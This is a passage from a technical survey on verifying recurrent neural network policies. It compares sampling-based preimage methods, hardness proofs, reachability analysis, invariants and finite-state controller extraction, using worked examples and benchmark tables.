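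The permitted 0.5% is a more serious problem for hidden states. In the settings considered earlier, the feasible hidden states have zero volume, so all of them could lie in the violating part of a "safe" box. In the one-number memory, for example, the inputs 1, 0, 1 give h = 0.625. If the margin is negative only between 0.62495 and 0.62505, the violating interval is 0.01% of H. The probability that 2,757 random samples all miss it is 76%, in which case ε-ProVe labels all of H safe. This label satisfies the guarantee, even though the policy violates the property 0.9% of the time if each input is 1 with probability 0.1. PREMAP's over-approximation would include the interval, however narrow it is.

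### Fewer boxes with random forests

ε-ProVe can return thousands of small boxes, which are hard to interpret and take up a lot of computer memory. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, address this with RF-ProVe, which they first released in November 2025. The method starts by drawing 20,000 random inputs and recording whether the network's output at each is in the target set. It uses these to train many small decision trees, each of which divides the input space into boxes by comparing one input at a time with a threshold.

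RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every training point is in the preimage. A box with few training points may meet this condition by chance, so RF-ProVe draws n = ln δ / ln R new points in it and discards the box if any of them falls outside the preimage. With δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is 1,379. RF-ProVe adds boxes tree by tree until their estimated coverage of the preimage, measured on a separate sample, reaches the desired share.

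The results below are for lunar lander, with a coverage target of 75%, and Dubinsrejoin, with a coverage target of 90%. In Dubinsrejoin, a network steers one aircraft to within a set distance of another. The error is the share of the returned boxes that lies outside the preimage.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
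| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe needed the fewest pieces on both tasks, and it was the only method to reach the target on Dubinsrejoin, where ε-ProVe had memory problems. ε-ProVe was faster on lunar lander. Much of RF-ProVe's accuracy comes from the fresh samples. Without them, its error on Dubinsrejoin rose from 0.3% to 3.4%.

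The measured errors are low, but the guarantees are weaker than they look. The first guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least a share R of an accepted box's volume lies in the preimage. This probability applies to each box separately, not to all the boxes together. If the method tests 1,024 candidates and each has a 0.1% chance of being accepted despite falling short of R, one such error would not be surprising. Roughly doubling the sample to 2,761 points per box would reduce the chance of any such error to 0.1% across all the candidates.

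Overlap causes another problem, because the proof adds the volumes of the boxes as if the boxes didn't overlap. If two boxes share 99% of their volume and each has an error of 0.5%, all in the part they don't share, the error of the combined region is almost 1%.

RF-ProVe's other guarantee uses the same coverage formula as ε-ProVe and requires enough training points to fill every small cell of the input space. With trees of depth 5, the cells have sides of 1/32, and the proof requires more than 10^15 training points for the eight inputs of lunar lander, but the experiments used 20,000. The coverage figures in the table are therefore sampling estimates that the theorem does not support.

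Marzari and colleagues also tested RF-ProVe on synthetic problems with up to 30 inputs. Coverage stayed above 75% and the error below 5%, though they had relaxed R to 0.95. These results are encouraging for small memories, but a tree of depth 5 makes at most five comparisons to reach a box, so each box restricts at most five entries of the hidden state. If the margin depends about equally on all 30 entries, few such boxes will lie inside the violating region.

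### Why the exact size is hard to compute

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violating inputs exactly is #P-hard, so a fast algorithm for doing this would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment makes each variable true or false, and it satisfies the formula if every clause is true. Counting the satisfying assignments is known to be #P-hard.

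The proof turns such a formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input x that is 0 or 1, and its negation becomes 1 − x. A clause with literals q_1, q_2 and q_3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3)

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, and an input counts as a violation if the sum equals the number of clauses. For example, the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c)" fails only when b and c are both false, so six of the eight assignments satisfy it. The network's output is 2 on the same six inputs. Since each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, counting the violations also counts the assignments.

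Marzari and Marchesini extend the argument to recurrent policies by treating h as the input. The construction fits into one step of a simple ReLU network. Each entry of the new hidden state computes ReLU(1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3) for one clause, and the margin is the sum of these entries. The margin is zero, which counts as a violation, exactly when every clause is true.

The published counting proof works only if every input is 0 or 1. With real-valued inputs, the clause "a or b or c" also accepts the point (½, ½, 0), because the inputs sum to 1 and 1 − ReLU(1 − 1) is 1. If each input can be 0, ½ or 1, 23 of the 27 points violate the property, compared with seven of the eight points when each input is 0 or 1. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) constructs a network on which no real-valued input scores higher than the 0/1 point it rounds to, so deciding whether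 any violation exists is still hard.

The proof extends to volumes if each input first passes through a steep ramp that stays at 0 up to ½ and reaches 1 just above it. Outside the thin strips where the ramp rises, the rest of the network receives only 0s and 1s. Each satisfying assignment of the N variables then contributes a cube of volume 2^−N, apart from the strips. If the strips are thin enough, the total volume determines the exact number of satisfying assignments, so computing the volume exactly is #P-hard too.

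These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to analyse, not that a trained policy is one of them. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on networks whose weights receive small random changes, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. The hard cases are therefore not confined to a few exact settings of the weights. But adding noise to a network designed to be hard is very different from training one on a task.

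The hardness also concerns exact answers. Random sampling can still estimate the region's share of H to within a fraction of a percentage point, but it cannot guarantee an estimate within, say, a factor of two, because that would require distinguishing a tiny region from an empty one.

Marzari and Marchesini's proof sketch lets h take any value in the space, including infeasible hidden states. It therefore shows that the violating region is hard to measure, but not that the violating set is. The result can be extended to the violating set for a specially designed environment. Suppose the environment sends N arbitrary bits and the policy stores each in its own entry of the hidden state. Every combination of bits is then feasible, and if the next step evaluates the formula, the number of violating hidden states equals the number of satisfying assignments. Real environments may allow far fewer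 histories. If only a few thousand can lead to the observation o, checking them one by one is easy, even if the violating region is very complicated.

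## Which hidden states can be proved reachable or unreachable?

Finding one history that ends in the violating region proves a violation. Proving that no such history exists is harder. The usual approach is to over-approximate the reachable set, which is the set of hidden states the policy can be in after a given number of steps. If the over-approximation does not overlap the violating region, no history of that length causes a violation.

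Every method needs some assumption about the environment, because the environment determines which observations can follow one another. Some methods assume only that each observation lies in a fixed range, while others need a full model of how the environment responds to each action. A range is easier to justify, but it allows more histories that can't happen. For the one-number memory, a method that assumes only that each input is 0 or 1 has to allow all eight histories, even if the environment never produces two 1s in a row.

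### How simple bounds admit impossible hidden states

The simplest over-approximation is a box, which sets separate limits on each quantity. Hosseini and colleagues compute boxes using bound propagation through time. The method starts from limits on the environment's state and the hidden state, computes limits for the next step, and repeats. This is fast, but it loses the relationships between the quantities.

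They illustrate the method with a small network whose two inputs, x_1 and x_2, can take any values from 0 to 1 at every step. The network computes

y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)

z_t = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + z_{t−1})

The memory z starts at 0. Since y_1 is between 0 and 1 and y_2 between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic puts y_1 − y_2 between −2 and 1. The upper limit on z therefore rises by 1 at every step, and its interval grows from [0, 1] to [0, 2] to [0, 3].

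In fact, z is always 0. If x_2 is at least x_1, then y_1 − y_2 = (x_2 − x_1) − (x_1 + x_2) = −2x_1. Otherwise y_1 is 0 and the difference is −(x_1 + x_2). Neither expression can be positive, so z never rises. The interval calculation goes wrong because it combines the largest y_1 with the smallest y_2, and no input produces both. y_1 is 1 only when x_1 is 0 and x_2 is 1, and then y_2 is also 1.

After three steps, every value in the interval [0, 3] except 0 is spurious, meaning the over-approximation contains it but no history produces it. Suppose the margin is 2.5 − z. The bounds rule out a violation at steps 1 and 2, but at step 3 the verifier must return "unknown", even though the policy is safe.

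Sloping bounds like PREMAP's reduce the error. With the same upper line as before, (v + 1)/2, y_1 is at most (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2. Subtracting y_2 = x_1 + x_2 gives

y_1 − y_2 ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x_1 − 0.5x_2 ≤ 0.5

The upper limit on z now rises by only 0.5 per step. This is tight enough to prove safety at steps 3 and 4, but not at step 5, where the limit reaches 2.5. Ko and colleagues used sloping bounds for recurrent networks in 2019, and Marzari and Marchesini adapted that method as a baseline for RNN-ProVe.

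### Searching all histories up to a fixed length

An exact answer requires keeping track of which inputs produced which hidden state. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) does this by unrolling the network into one copy per step, with each copy passing its hidden state to the next. The result is a feedforward network that takes the whole sequence of observations and computes the same output as the original.

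They then translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear conditions on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Each ReLU needs a variable d that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ ud, y ≤ v − l(1 − d)

These conditions force y to equal v when d is 1 and to be 0 when d is 0. The analyst must also use linear conditions, which may differ from case to case, to describe the environment's starting states, its response to each action and the agent's observations.

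The analyst adds the condition that the property fails and runs a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds in every run of that length. Akintunde and colleagues tested this on a policy with 16 hidden units, meant to keep a pendulum upright. They asked whether the pendulum could lean more than π/70 radians (about 2.6 degrees) to the left after three steps. The solver found a run in which the pendulum started upright and the agent pushed it the same way at every step until it leaned too far.

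The details of the translation greatly affect the number of variables and the time a query takes. Eight steps require 4,970 variables when each observation enters the unrolled network only at the step that needs it, but 11,130 when the network processes all the observations at the start and passes them along. One eight-step query took 0.7 seconds with the smaller version and 693 seconds with the larger one.

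The smaller version still adds a new unrolled network for every action, so ten actions require 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the recurrent layer. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, define each hidden state in terms of the previous one, whose variables the program already contains, so ten actions require only ten copies. Hosseini and colleagues speed this up by propagating bounds first. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is never negative or never positive, the ReLU no longer needs its variable d. In the small network above, x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so the solver can replace y_2 with x_1 + x_2.

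They compared the three methods on a lunar lander policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units each, in an environment with unpredictable wind. The query was whether the lander's tilt is always below π/30 radians (6 degrees) after a given number of steps. The time limit was 10,000 seconds.

| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 6 s | under 0.1 s |
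| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 8 | timeout | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The newest method needed only bound propagation for the first three steps, which explains its very short times there. Hosseini and colleagues describe it as around an order of magnitude faster than the 2023 method at larger step counts, but in their results for steps 4 to 10 it was between 1.3 and 4.1 times as fast across the three tilt limits they tried. The times for the 2023 method come from their own implementation of it. Ten steps is only a small part of a landing, and the tenth step alone raised the time from 235 to 396 seconds.

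These experiments checked the lander's tilt, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that conditions on hidden states would be easy to include. To verify a policy at an observation o, an analyst could require that the observation at step t equals o and that f(h_t, o) ≤ 0. A solution would be a violating history and its hidden state. If there were no solution for any t up to T, no history of up to T steps could violate the property at o. Without the condition on the observation, the solver could return a hidden state that occurs only with other observations.

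The result depends on the model of the environment. The pendulum and the lander both involve sines and cosines, which linear conditions can't express exactly, so both teams used approximations. A safety proof carries over to the original environment only if the approximation allows every transition that the original allows, and even a very close approximation can leave some out.

### Histories of unlimited length

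Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem is decidable for any fixed number of steps, because it reduces to a finite mixed-integer program. If the number of steps is unlimited, Bollig's result rules out a general algorithm when every input sequence is possible. Hosseini and colleagues show that the problem is also undecidable when the environment returns each action to the agent as its next observation, because the network can then simulate any computer program. The problem becomes decidable if the environment and the memory are both finite, as with finite-state controllers.

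For some policies, a proof can still cover histories of any length. Such a proof often uses an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If no state in the invariant violates the property, no history does. In the small network above, the set containing only z = 0 is an invariant, because z starts at 0 and every step keeps it there. Checking one step is therefore enough to prove safety at every step, whereas the interval bounds keep growing.

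*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) looks for invariants whose bounds grow in proportion to time. In its example, a network updates its memory m to ReLU(m + x), where each input x lies between −3 and 3. The proposed invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1) at the start of step t. It holds at step 1 because the memory starts at 0. If it holds at step t, the new memory is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. After five steps, the output is therefore at most 15 and can't have reached 16.

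Their tool, RnnVerify, automates this argument. It turns each memory unit into an ordinary input whose range the invariant limits, adds an input for the time, and passes the resulting feedforward network to a standard verifier. The network's size doesn't depend on how many steps the query covers. An analyst could also fix the observation at o, leaving only the hidden state and the time unknown. If the verifier finds a violation, the result is inconclusive, because the memory values it used might be impossible at that time. The tool then tries tighter limits. When a layer has several memory units, the limit on each depends on the limits on the others, so the tool uses a mixed-integer program to choose them all together.

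In one comparison, RnnVerify settled a query covering 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. On larger networks that identify speakers from their voices, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries (67%) and left the rest undecided. It generally proved fewer queries about long sequences, because the limits it places on the memory values keep widening with time, while the range of the actual values usually doesn't.

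Jacoby and colleagues assume only a range for each input. Hosseini and colleagues use invariants that also cover the environment's state, so they can account for how the agent's actions affect what it observes next. One way to find such an invariant is to collect the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a further step adds none. Another is to start from every conceivable combination of environment state and hidden state, and apply the update until all the remaining combinations satisfy the property.

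They tested this on cart-pole. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they proved in under 12 seconds per query that the pole stays within each of four tilt limits forever. The search was less predictable for a policy with one layer of 32 units. It found an invariant for a limit of π/40 in 41 seconds but ran out of time on π/30 and π/10, although the π/40 proof also covers these looser limits.

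### Exact sets of hidden states

A counterexample is a single member of the violating set. To find the whole set, an analyst needs an exact description of the reachable hidden states. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, compute one from star sets. A star set consists of all points of the form

c + α_1v_1 + α_2v_2 + … + α_mv_m

where c and the v's are fixed vectors and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear conditions. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes only the vectors, and each new input adds more coefficients. If the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, the method cuts the star in two at zero, so that the ReLU is linear on each part. In the small network above, the cut for y_1 separates the inputs with x_2 ≥ x_1 from the others, and z is 0 in both parts.

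Each star keeps the coefficients of all the earlier inputs. Adding the condition that the output is unsafe leaves a star that describes both the unsafe outputs and the input sequences that lead to them. Tran and colleagues use this to compute every counterexample within the permitted inputs. The same operation would work on hidden states, with f(h, o) ≤ 0 as the added condition.

With n memory units, there may be up to 2^(Tn) stars of hidden states after T steps, but the actual number depends heavily on the input. In tests of a small network on 25 inputs, some inputs needed only one star even after 20 steps. Another needed 3 stars after 5 steps, 34 after 10, 377 after 15 and 4,181 after 20, and the 20-step calculation took 378 seconds. A faster version encloses each ReLU in a triangle instead of cutting the stars, but this brings back spurious hidden states.

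The set is "exact" under the assumption that each input varies independently within a small range. Like other robustness checks, this one does not model the environment, so the set can still contain hidden states that no real history produces.

The results from Tran and colleagues also cast doubt on RnnVerify. Jacoby and colleagues had reported that the small network was robust around all 25 inputs for every length from 2 to 20 steps, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 at 20 steps. Part of the disagreement may arise because Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the second-placed label could overtake the correct one, whereas Tran and colleagues counted any change of label. But RnnVerify also declared all 25 inputs robust when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted deviation from 0.01 to 1, which suggests a fault in the software. A counterexample is easier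 to trust than a verdict of "safe" because anyone can check it by running the network.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, store all the pieces of a reachable set in one object, called a hybrid zonotope. It is the set of points

c + G_c ξ_c + G_b ξ_b

where c is a vector and G_c and G_b are matrices. Each entry of ξ_c can take any value from −1 to 1, each entry of ξ_b is either −1 or 1, and all the entries together must satisfy a list of linear equations. Every allowed choice of ξ_b gives one convex piece. Nine binary entries can therefore describe up to 512 pieces. Each ReLU whose input can have either sign adds one binary entry, so the description grows in proportion to the number of such ReLUs, while the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The difficulty returns when an analyst asks whether the set is empty,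 because answering requires a mixed-integer program.

Zhang and Xu assume that the memory starts at zero and that a second recurrent network describes the environment. At each step, their algorithm computes the exact set of hidden states for every layer. It pairs each hidden state only with values that come from the same starting state, which avoids false combinations like those in the small network.

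Their main test used a network with 4 memory units to represent two carts connected by springs and dampers, and one with 8 memory units to control them. Over five steps, the number of ReLUs with an undetermined sign grew to nine, so nine binary entries gave the exact set. With only two binary entries and triangles for the other ReLUs, the algorithm returned a larger set that contained the exact one. These networks are tiny, so the test doesn't show how well the exact method would work with a memory of realistic size.

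### From reachable hidden states to the violating set

The one-number memory makes a convenient example, because its hidden states after three inputs already form a hybrid zonotope. Let ξ_i be −1 if input i is 0, and 1 if it is 1. Then

h = 0.4375 + 0.0625ξ_1 + 0.125ξ_2 + 0.25ξ_3

and the eight combinations give the eight hidden states. The rule against consecutive 1s adds the conditions ξ_1 + ξ_2 ≤ 0 and ξ_2 + ξ_3 ≤ 0, which leave five. (An extra entry of ξ_c turns each inequality into an equation.) The margin is 0.6 − h, so a violation also requires

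0.0625ξ_1 + 0.125ξ_2 + 0.25ξ_3 ≥ 0.1625

Only ξ = (1, −1, 1) meets all the conditions. It stands for the history 1, 0, 1 and the hidden state 0.625. If the current observation is 1, the last input must have been 0, so ξ_3 = −1. No combination with this value satisfies the inequality, so the violating set is empty.

The same steps would work for a ReLU policy in Zhang and Xu's framework. An analyst would pair each hidden state with the environment state at the same step, keep the pairs whose observation is o, and compute the margin for them. Keeping only those with a margin of zero or less gives the violating set at step t:

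Γ_t = {h in H_t(o) : f(h, o) ≤ 0}

H_t(o) is the set of hidden states that can occur at step t together with observation o. Zhang and Xu's rule for intersecting hybrid zonotopes can impose both conditions, but they compute backward reachable sets of system states instead. In their test, such a set contains the starting positions and velocities that put the carts in an unsafe region at step 5.

Working backwards from the violating region could sometimes give an answer sooner. In the one-number memory, a violation requires h/2 + x/2 ≥ 0.6, where h is the memory before the last input x. If the current observation is 1, x must be 0, so h would have to be at least 1.2, but the memory never exceeds 1. One backward step therefore rules out a violation after histories of any length, while the forward calculation covered only three inputs.

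Backward analysis is much harder for larger systems. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) say there is little research on it partly because known techniques scale poorly. Their method covers only controllers without memory. They distinguish states that may lead to a given set from states that must lead to it. A proof that rules out violations has to consider every state that may lead to one, including states that do so only under certain disturbances, such as a gust of wind.

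### What a proof adds to sampling

A sound verdict of "no violation" covers every history that the model and the step limit allow, including those that random sampling would almost never produce. If a million random histories contain no violation, an analyst can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the violation rate is below about 7 in a million, but only for the distribution that produced the sample. If no violating history exists, the rate is zero for every distribution over the allowed histories. It therefore stays zero even if some histories become much more common after deployment, as long as the environment still behaves in ways the model allows.

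These methods don't estimate how often violations occur. Their models specify what can happen next but not how likely it is, so a history that occurs once in a billion runs counts the same as one that occurs every day.

A sound proof may not cover rounding, and in a recurrent network rounding can change which hidden states are reachable. Suppose the one-number memory h has the margin 1 − h. In exact arithmetic, the memory is 1 − 2^−n after n consecutive 1s and stays below 1 after any history, so the policy is provably safe. But in single precision with the usual rounding to the nearest number, 25 consecutive 1s bring the stored value to exactly 1, so the margin is 0 and the property is violated.

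Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues point out that this only ensures a correct verdict about the exact mathematical network. Adding a fixed allowance for rounding at each step of the policy would help, but the analyst would need to know the order in which the machine performs its operations, which can vary from run to run on parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors can have a known limit that a proof can take into account.

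## Can the memory be replaced by a finite machine and checked exactly?

Exact reachability tracks sets of real-valued hidden states, which can split into thousands of pieces within 20 steps. Another approach replaces the hidden state with a memory that has finitely many values, called nodes. The resulting finite-state controller has a starting node, a rule α that uses the current node and observation to pick an action, and a rule η that picks the next node. If the environment also has finitely many states, a computer can calculate exactly how often the controller violates a property.

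### Turning hidden states into nodes

Koul, Fern and Greydanus introduced quantised bottleneck insertion in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018). They run a trained policy, record its hidden states, and train an autoencoder on them, which is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Each entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1, so a code with B entries has at most 3^B values. They insert the autoencoder into the policy's memory loop, so that each step starts from a rebuilt hidden state, and each code becomes a node. A second autoencoder does the same for observations. They then run the modified policy, list the transitions it makes, and merge nodes that lead to the same behaviour.

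On the Atari game Pong, this produced a machine with three nodes that scored 21, the same as the original network. The size of the bottleneck is separate from the size of the hidden state, and only the codes that actually occur become nodes. For Breakout, a code with 64 entries allowed 3^64 values, but the policy used 1,898 of them, and merging left eight nodes. Marzari and Marchesini object that such methods scale exponentially with the size of the hidden state and suit only small networks, which is true of a method that lays a grid over the hidden states.

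Hidden states can be grouped without the bottleneck. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) also groups them with k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, and finds each transition by applying the network's update to the hidden state that represents the group.

### Checking the controller

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, combine an extracted controller with a model of the environment. The model gives T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The pairs (s, n) of environment state and node then form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. If z is the observation in state s, and the next node does not depend on the action, the chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

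η(n′ | n, z) · Σ_a α(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a)

A probabilistic model checker solves linear equations for this chain to find, for example, the probability that the agent reaches its goal without a collision in a run of any length. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds a chain directly from a neural network, but only for policies without memory, because memory would add real-valued hidden states to the pairs.

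If the controller fails the property, Carr and colleagues collect the pairs (s, n) responsible and measure how random the controller's actions are there. Nearly random actions suggest that the network has seen too little of these situations, so they retrain the network on runs that start from those situations. If the actions are definite but wrong, they enlarge the bottleneck. In their small example, three positions look identical to the agent, which must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one node that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its choice is deterministic, so the procedure adds memory, and a controller with two nodes that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

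The main test was a square grid with fixed obstacles and one that moves at random. On a 5×5 grid, the final controller reached the goal safely with probability 0.95. The whole procedure took 312 seconds, including only 2.2 seconds of model checking. On a 30×30 grid, the model had 4,045,840 states, and the procedure reached a probability of 0.97 after 17 hours. A 40×40 grid exceeded the time limit of about 28 hours. Gains from extra memory mostly levelled off at six to eight nodes.

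Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2% of the optimum, which is roughly true for their smallest grids and mazes. But on a 4×4 delivery task with slippery movement, the controller succeeded with probability 0.80, or 0.85 with a more elaborate version of the method, while a conventional solver reached 0.90. For the 10×10 grid with a moving obstacle, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) reports 0.90, but the 2021 paper reports 0.85 with exactly the same running time. At least one of these entries is probably wrong.

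### A three-node example

These experiments measured success over whole runs, but the same chain can answer the question about a fixed observation o. The analyst lists the nodes in which the controller chooses the prohibited action at o. The violation rate at step t is then

P(a listed node and observation o at step t) / P(observation o at step t)

The one-number memory shows the calculation. Its update is h′ = h/2 + x/2, and it violates the property when h is 0.6 or more. A bottleneck with one entry gives three nodes. Suppose node A stands for h below 0.2, B for h from 0.2 up to 0.6, and C for anything higher, and that the bottleneck rebuilds them as 0, 0.5 and 0.75. Applying the update to these three values gives the whole machine:

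| Node | Rebuilt h | Next node if x = 0 | Next node if x = 1 | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A (h = 0) | B (h = 0.5) | no |
| B | 0.5 | B (h = 0.25) | C (h = 0.75) | no |
| C | 0.75 | B (h = 0.375) | C (h = 0.875) | yes |

In the world without consecutive 1s, a 1 follows each 0 with probability 0.1, so the environment's state is simply the last input. Starting from (0, A), the chain has these probabilities after three inputs:

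| Last input and node | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0, A | 0.729 |
| 0, B | 0.180 |
| 1, B | 0.081 |
| 1, C | 0.010 |

The next observation is 0 with probability 0.9 if the last input was 0, and with certainty if it was 1. The probabilities of each node together with observation 0 are therefore

A: 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561

B: 0.9 × 0.180 + 0.081 = 0.243

C: 0.010

These add up to 0.9091, so when a 0 arrives, the machine is in A with probability 72.2%, in B with 26.7% and in C with 1.1%. The violation rate is 1.1%. If the observation is 1, the rate is zero, because the machine is in C only after a 1. Both rates match the earlier count of histories.

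The machine makes the same decision as the network after all eight histories of three inputs, but not always after longer ones. After 1, 0, 0, 1, the network's hidden state is 0.5625, which is safe, while the machine is in C. They differ because of the rebuilding step. In the network, the effect of a 1 halves with every later input, but the machine resets h from 0.25 to 0.5 whenever it stays in B, so it never returns to A. In the long run, the violation rate at observation 0 is exactly 10% for the machine. It is 1% for the network, because in this world the network violates the property only when the last three inputs are 1, 0, 1.

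The machine can also satisfy a property that the network violates. Suppose the bottleneck rebuilds B as 0.38, the average hidden state in B over a long run. An input of 0 now leads from B to A, since 0.38/2 is 0.19, and only a second consecutive 1 leads to C. This world has no consecutive 1s, so the model checker proves that the machine never violates the property, although the network violates it 1% of the time. The refinement procedure wouldn't catch this, because it starts only when the controller fails.

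Four nodes are enough for an exact machine in this world. One stands for histories ending in 1, 0, 1; one for other histories ending in 1; one for histories ending in 1, 0; and one for the rest.

### Controllers from deep reinforcement learning

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use reinforcement learning to train a recurrent policy for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard models of environments with partial observability. They then extract a controller from the policy's recorded behaviour. Their system, Lexpop, offers two ways to extract the controller, and neither needs access to the policy's hidden states.

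Alergia, an algorithm for learning automata, arranges the recorded runs in a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges points of the tree if a statistical test finds no difference in what the policy does afterwards. If the policy is equivalent to a finite controller, Alergia converges to that controller as the amount of data grows without limit. It tends to work poorly when there are many observations or actions. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a related merging method for recurrent networks with very large or infinite sets of inputs, which also compares hidden states.

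The other method, a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network (SIG), trains a second recurrent network to imitate the policy. A layer in this network uses the hidden state to assign a probability to each of a set of nodes. The analyst sets the number of nodes directly, which avoids the 3^B codes of a quantised bottleneck. During training, the layer outputs a smooth approximation of a random choice among the nodes, because the training algorithm needs a differentiable function. After training, Hudák and colleagues feed in every combination of node and observation and record the action and next-node probabilities.

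They compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading solver that works from the environment model, on seven tasks, with a 30-minute limit for SAYNT. The table below shows the results for six of them. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are probabilities of reaching a goal.

| Task | States | SAYNT | Recurrent policy (simulated) | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
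| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The extracted controllers beat SAYNT on the larger tasks and performed nearly as well as the recurrent policies. The SIG controllers averaged only three nodes. But the comparison is of overall performance, and two policies with the same score can still act differently at a particular observation. A violation rate depends on those actions.

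### Does the guarantee apply to the network?

Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the recurrent network. An extracted machine can behave differently from the original network. In Breakout, the network scored 773, but the best extracted machine scored 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never did. Koul and colleagues traced the failure to rare situations that the autoencoder reproduced badly, even though they had added random actions to make the training runs more varied.

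*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no general algorithm can check whether a finite machine and a recurrent network agree, for ReLU networks that assign probabilities to sequences and use exact arithmetic. On a real computer, the hidden state can take only finitely many values, so an exact finite machine exists. But a memory of 32 single-precision numbers has up to 2^1024 values, far too many to list.

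An analyst can test agreement by running the network in its environment and feeding the same history to the machine. If q is the probability that the two ever choose different actions during a run, their probabilities of a violation during a run differ by at most q, because they produce the same history until they first differ. After 10,000 runs without a difference, q is below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence. This is weak evidence about a rare observation o. If o occurs in only 1% of runs, the network's violation rate at o could still be almost 7%, even if the machine's is zero. In that case, the 10,000 runs would also have contained no violations by the network at o, so the analyst could have reached the same bound without a machine.

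A finite machine is more useful for finding violations. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses one this way for networks that accept or reject sequences. The method builds on L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by checking whether the network accepts particular sequences. Each time L* proposes an automaton, a model checker looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts but the specification forbids. If the network also accepts that sequence, the network violates the specification. Otherwise, L* uses the sequence to correct the automaton. When the model checker finds no such sequence, the method samples random sequences and tests whether the network accepts any that the automaton rejects.

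As with ε-ProVe's samples, n must be large enough that the test is unlikely to miss all such sequences, here if their probability is above ε. Allowing a risk of δ/2^i for the i-th test keeps the total risk over all tests below δ, and gives

n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

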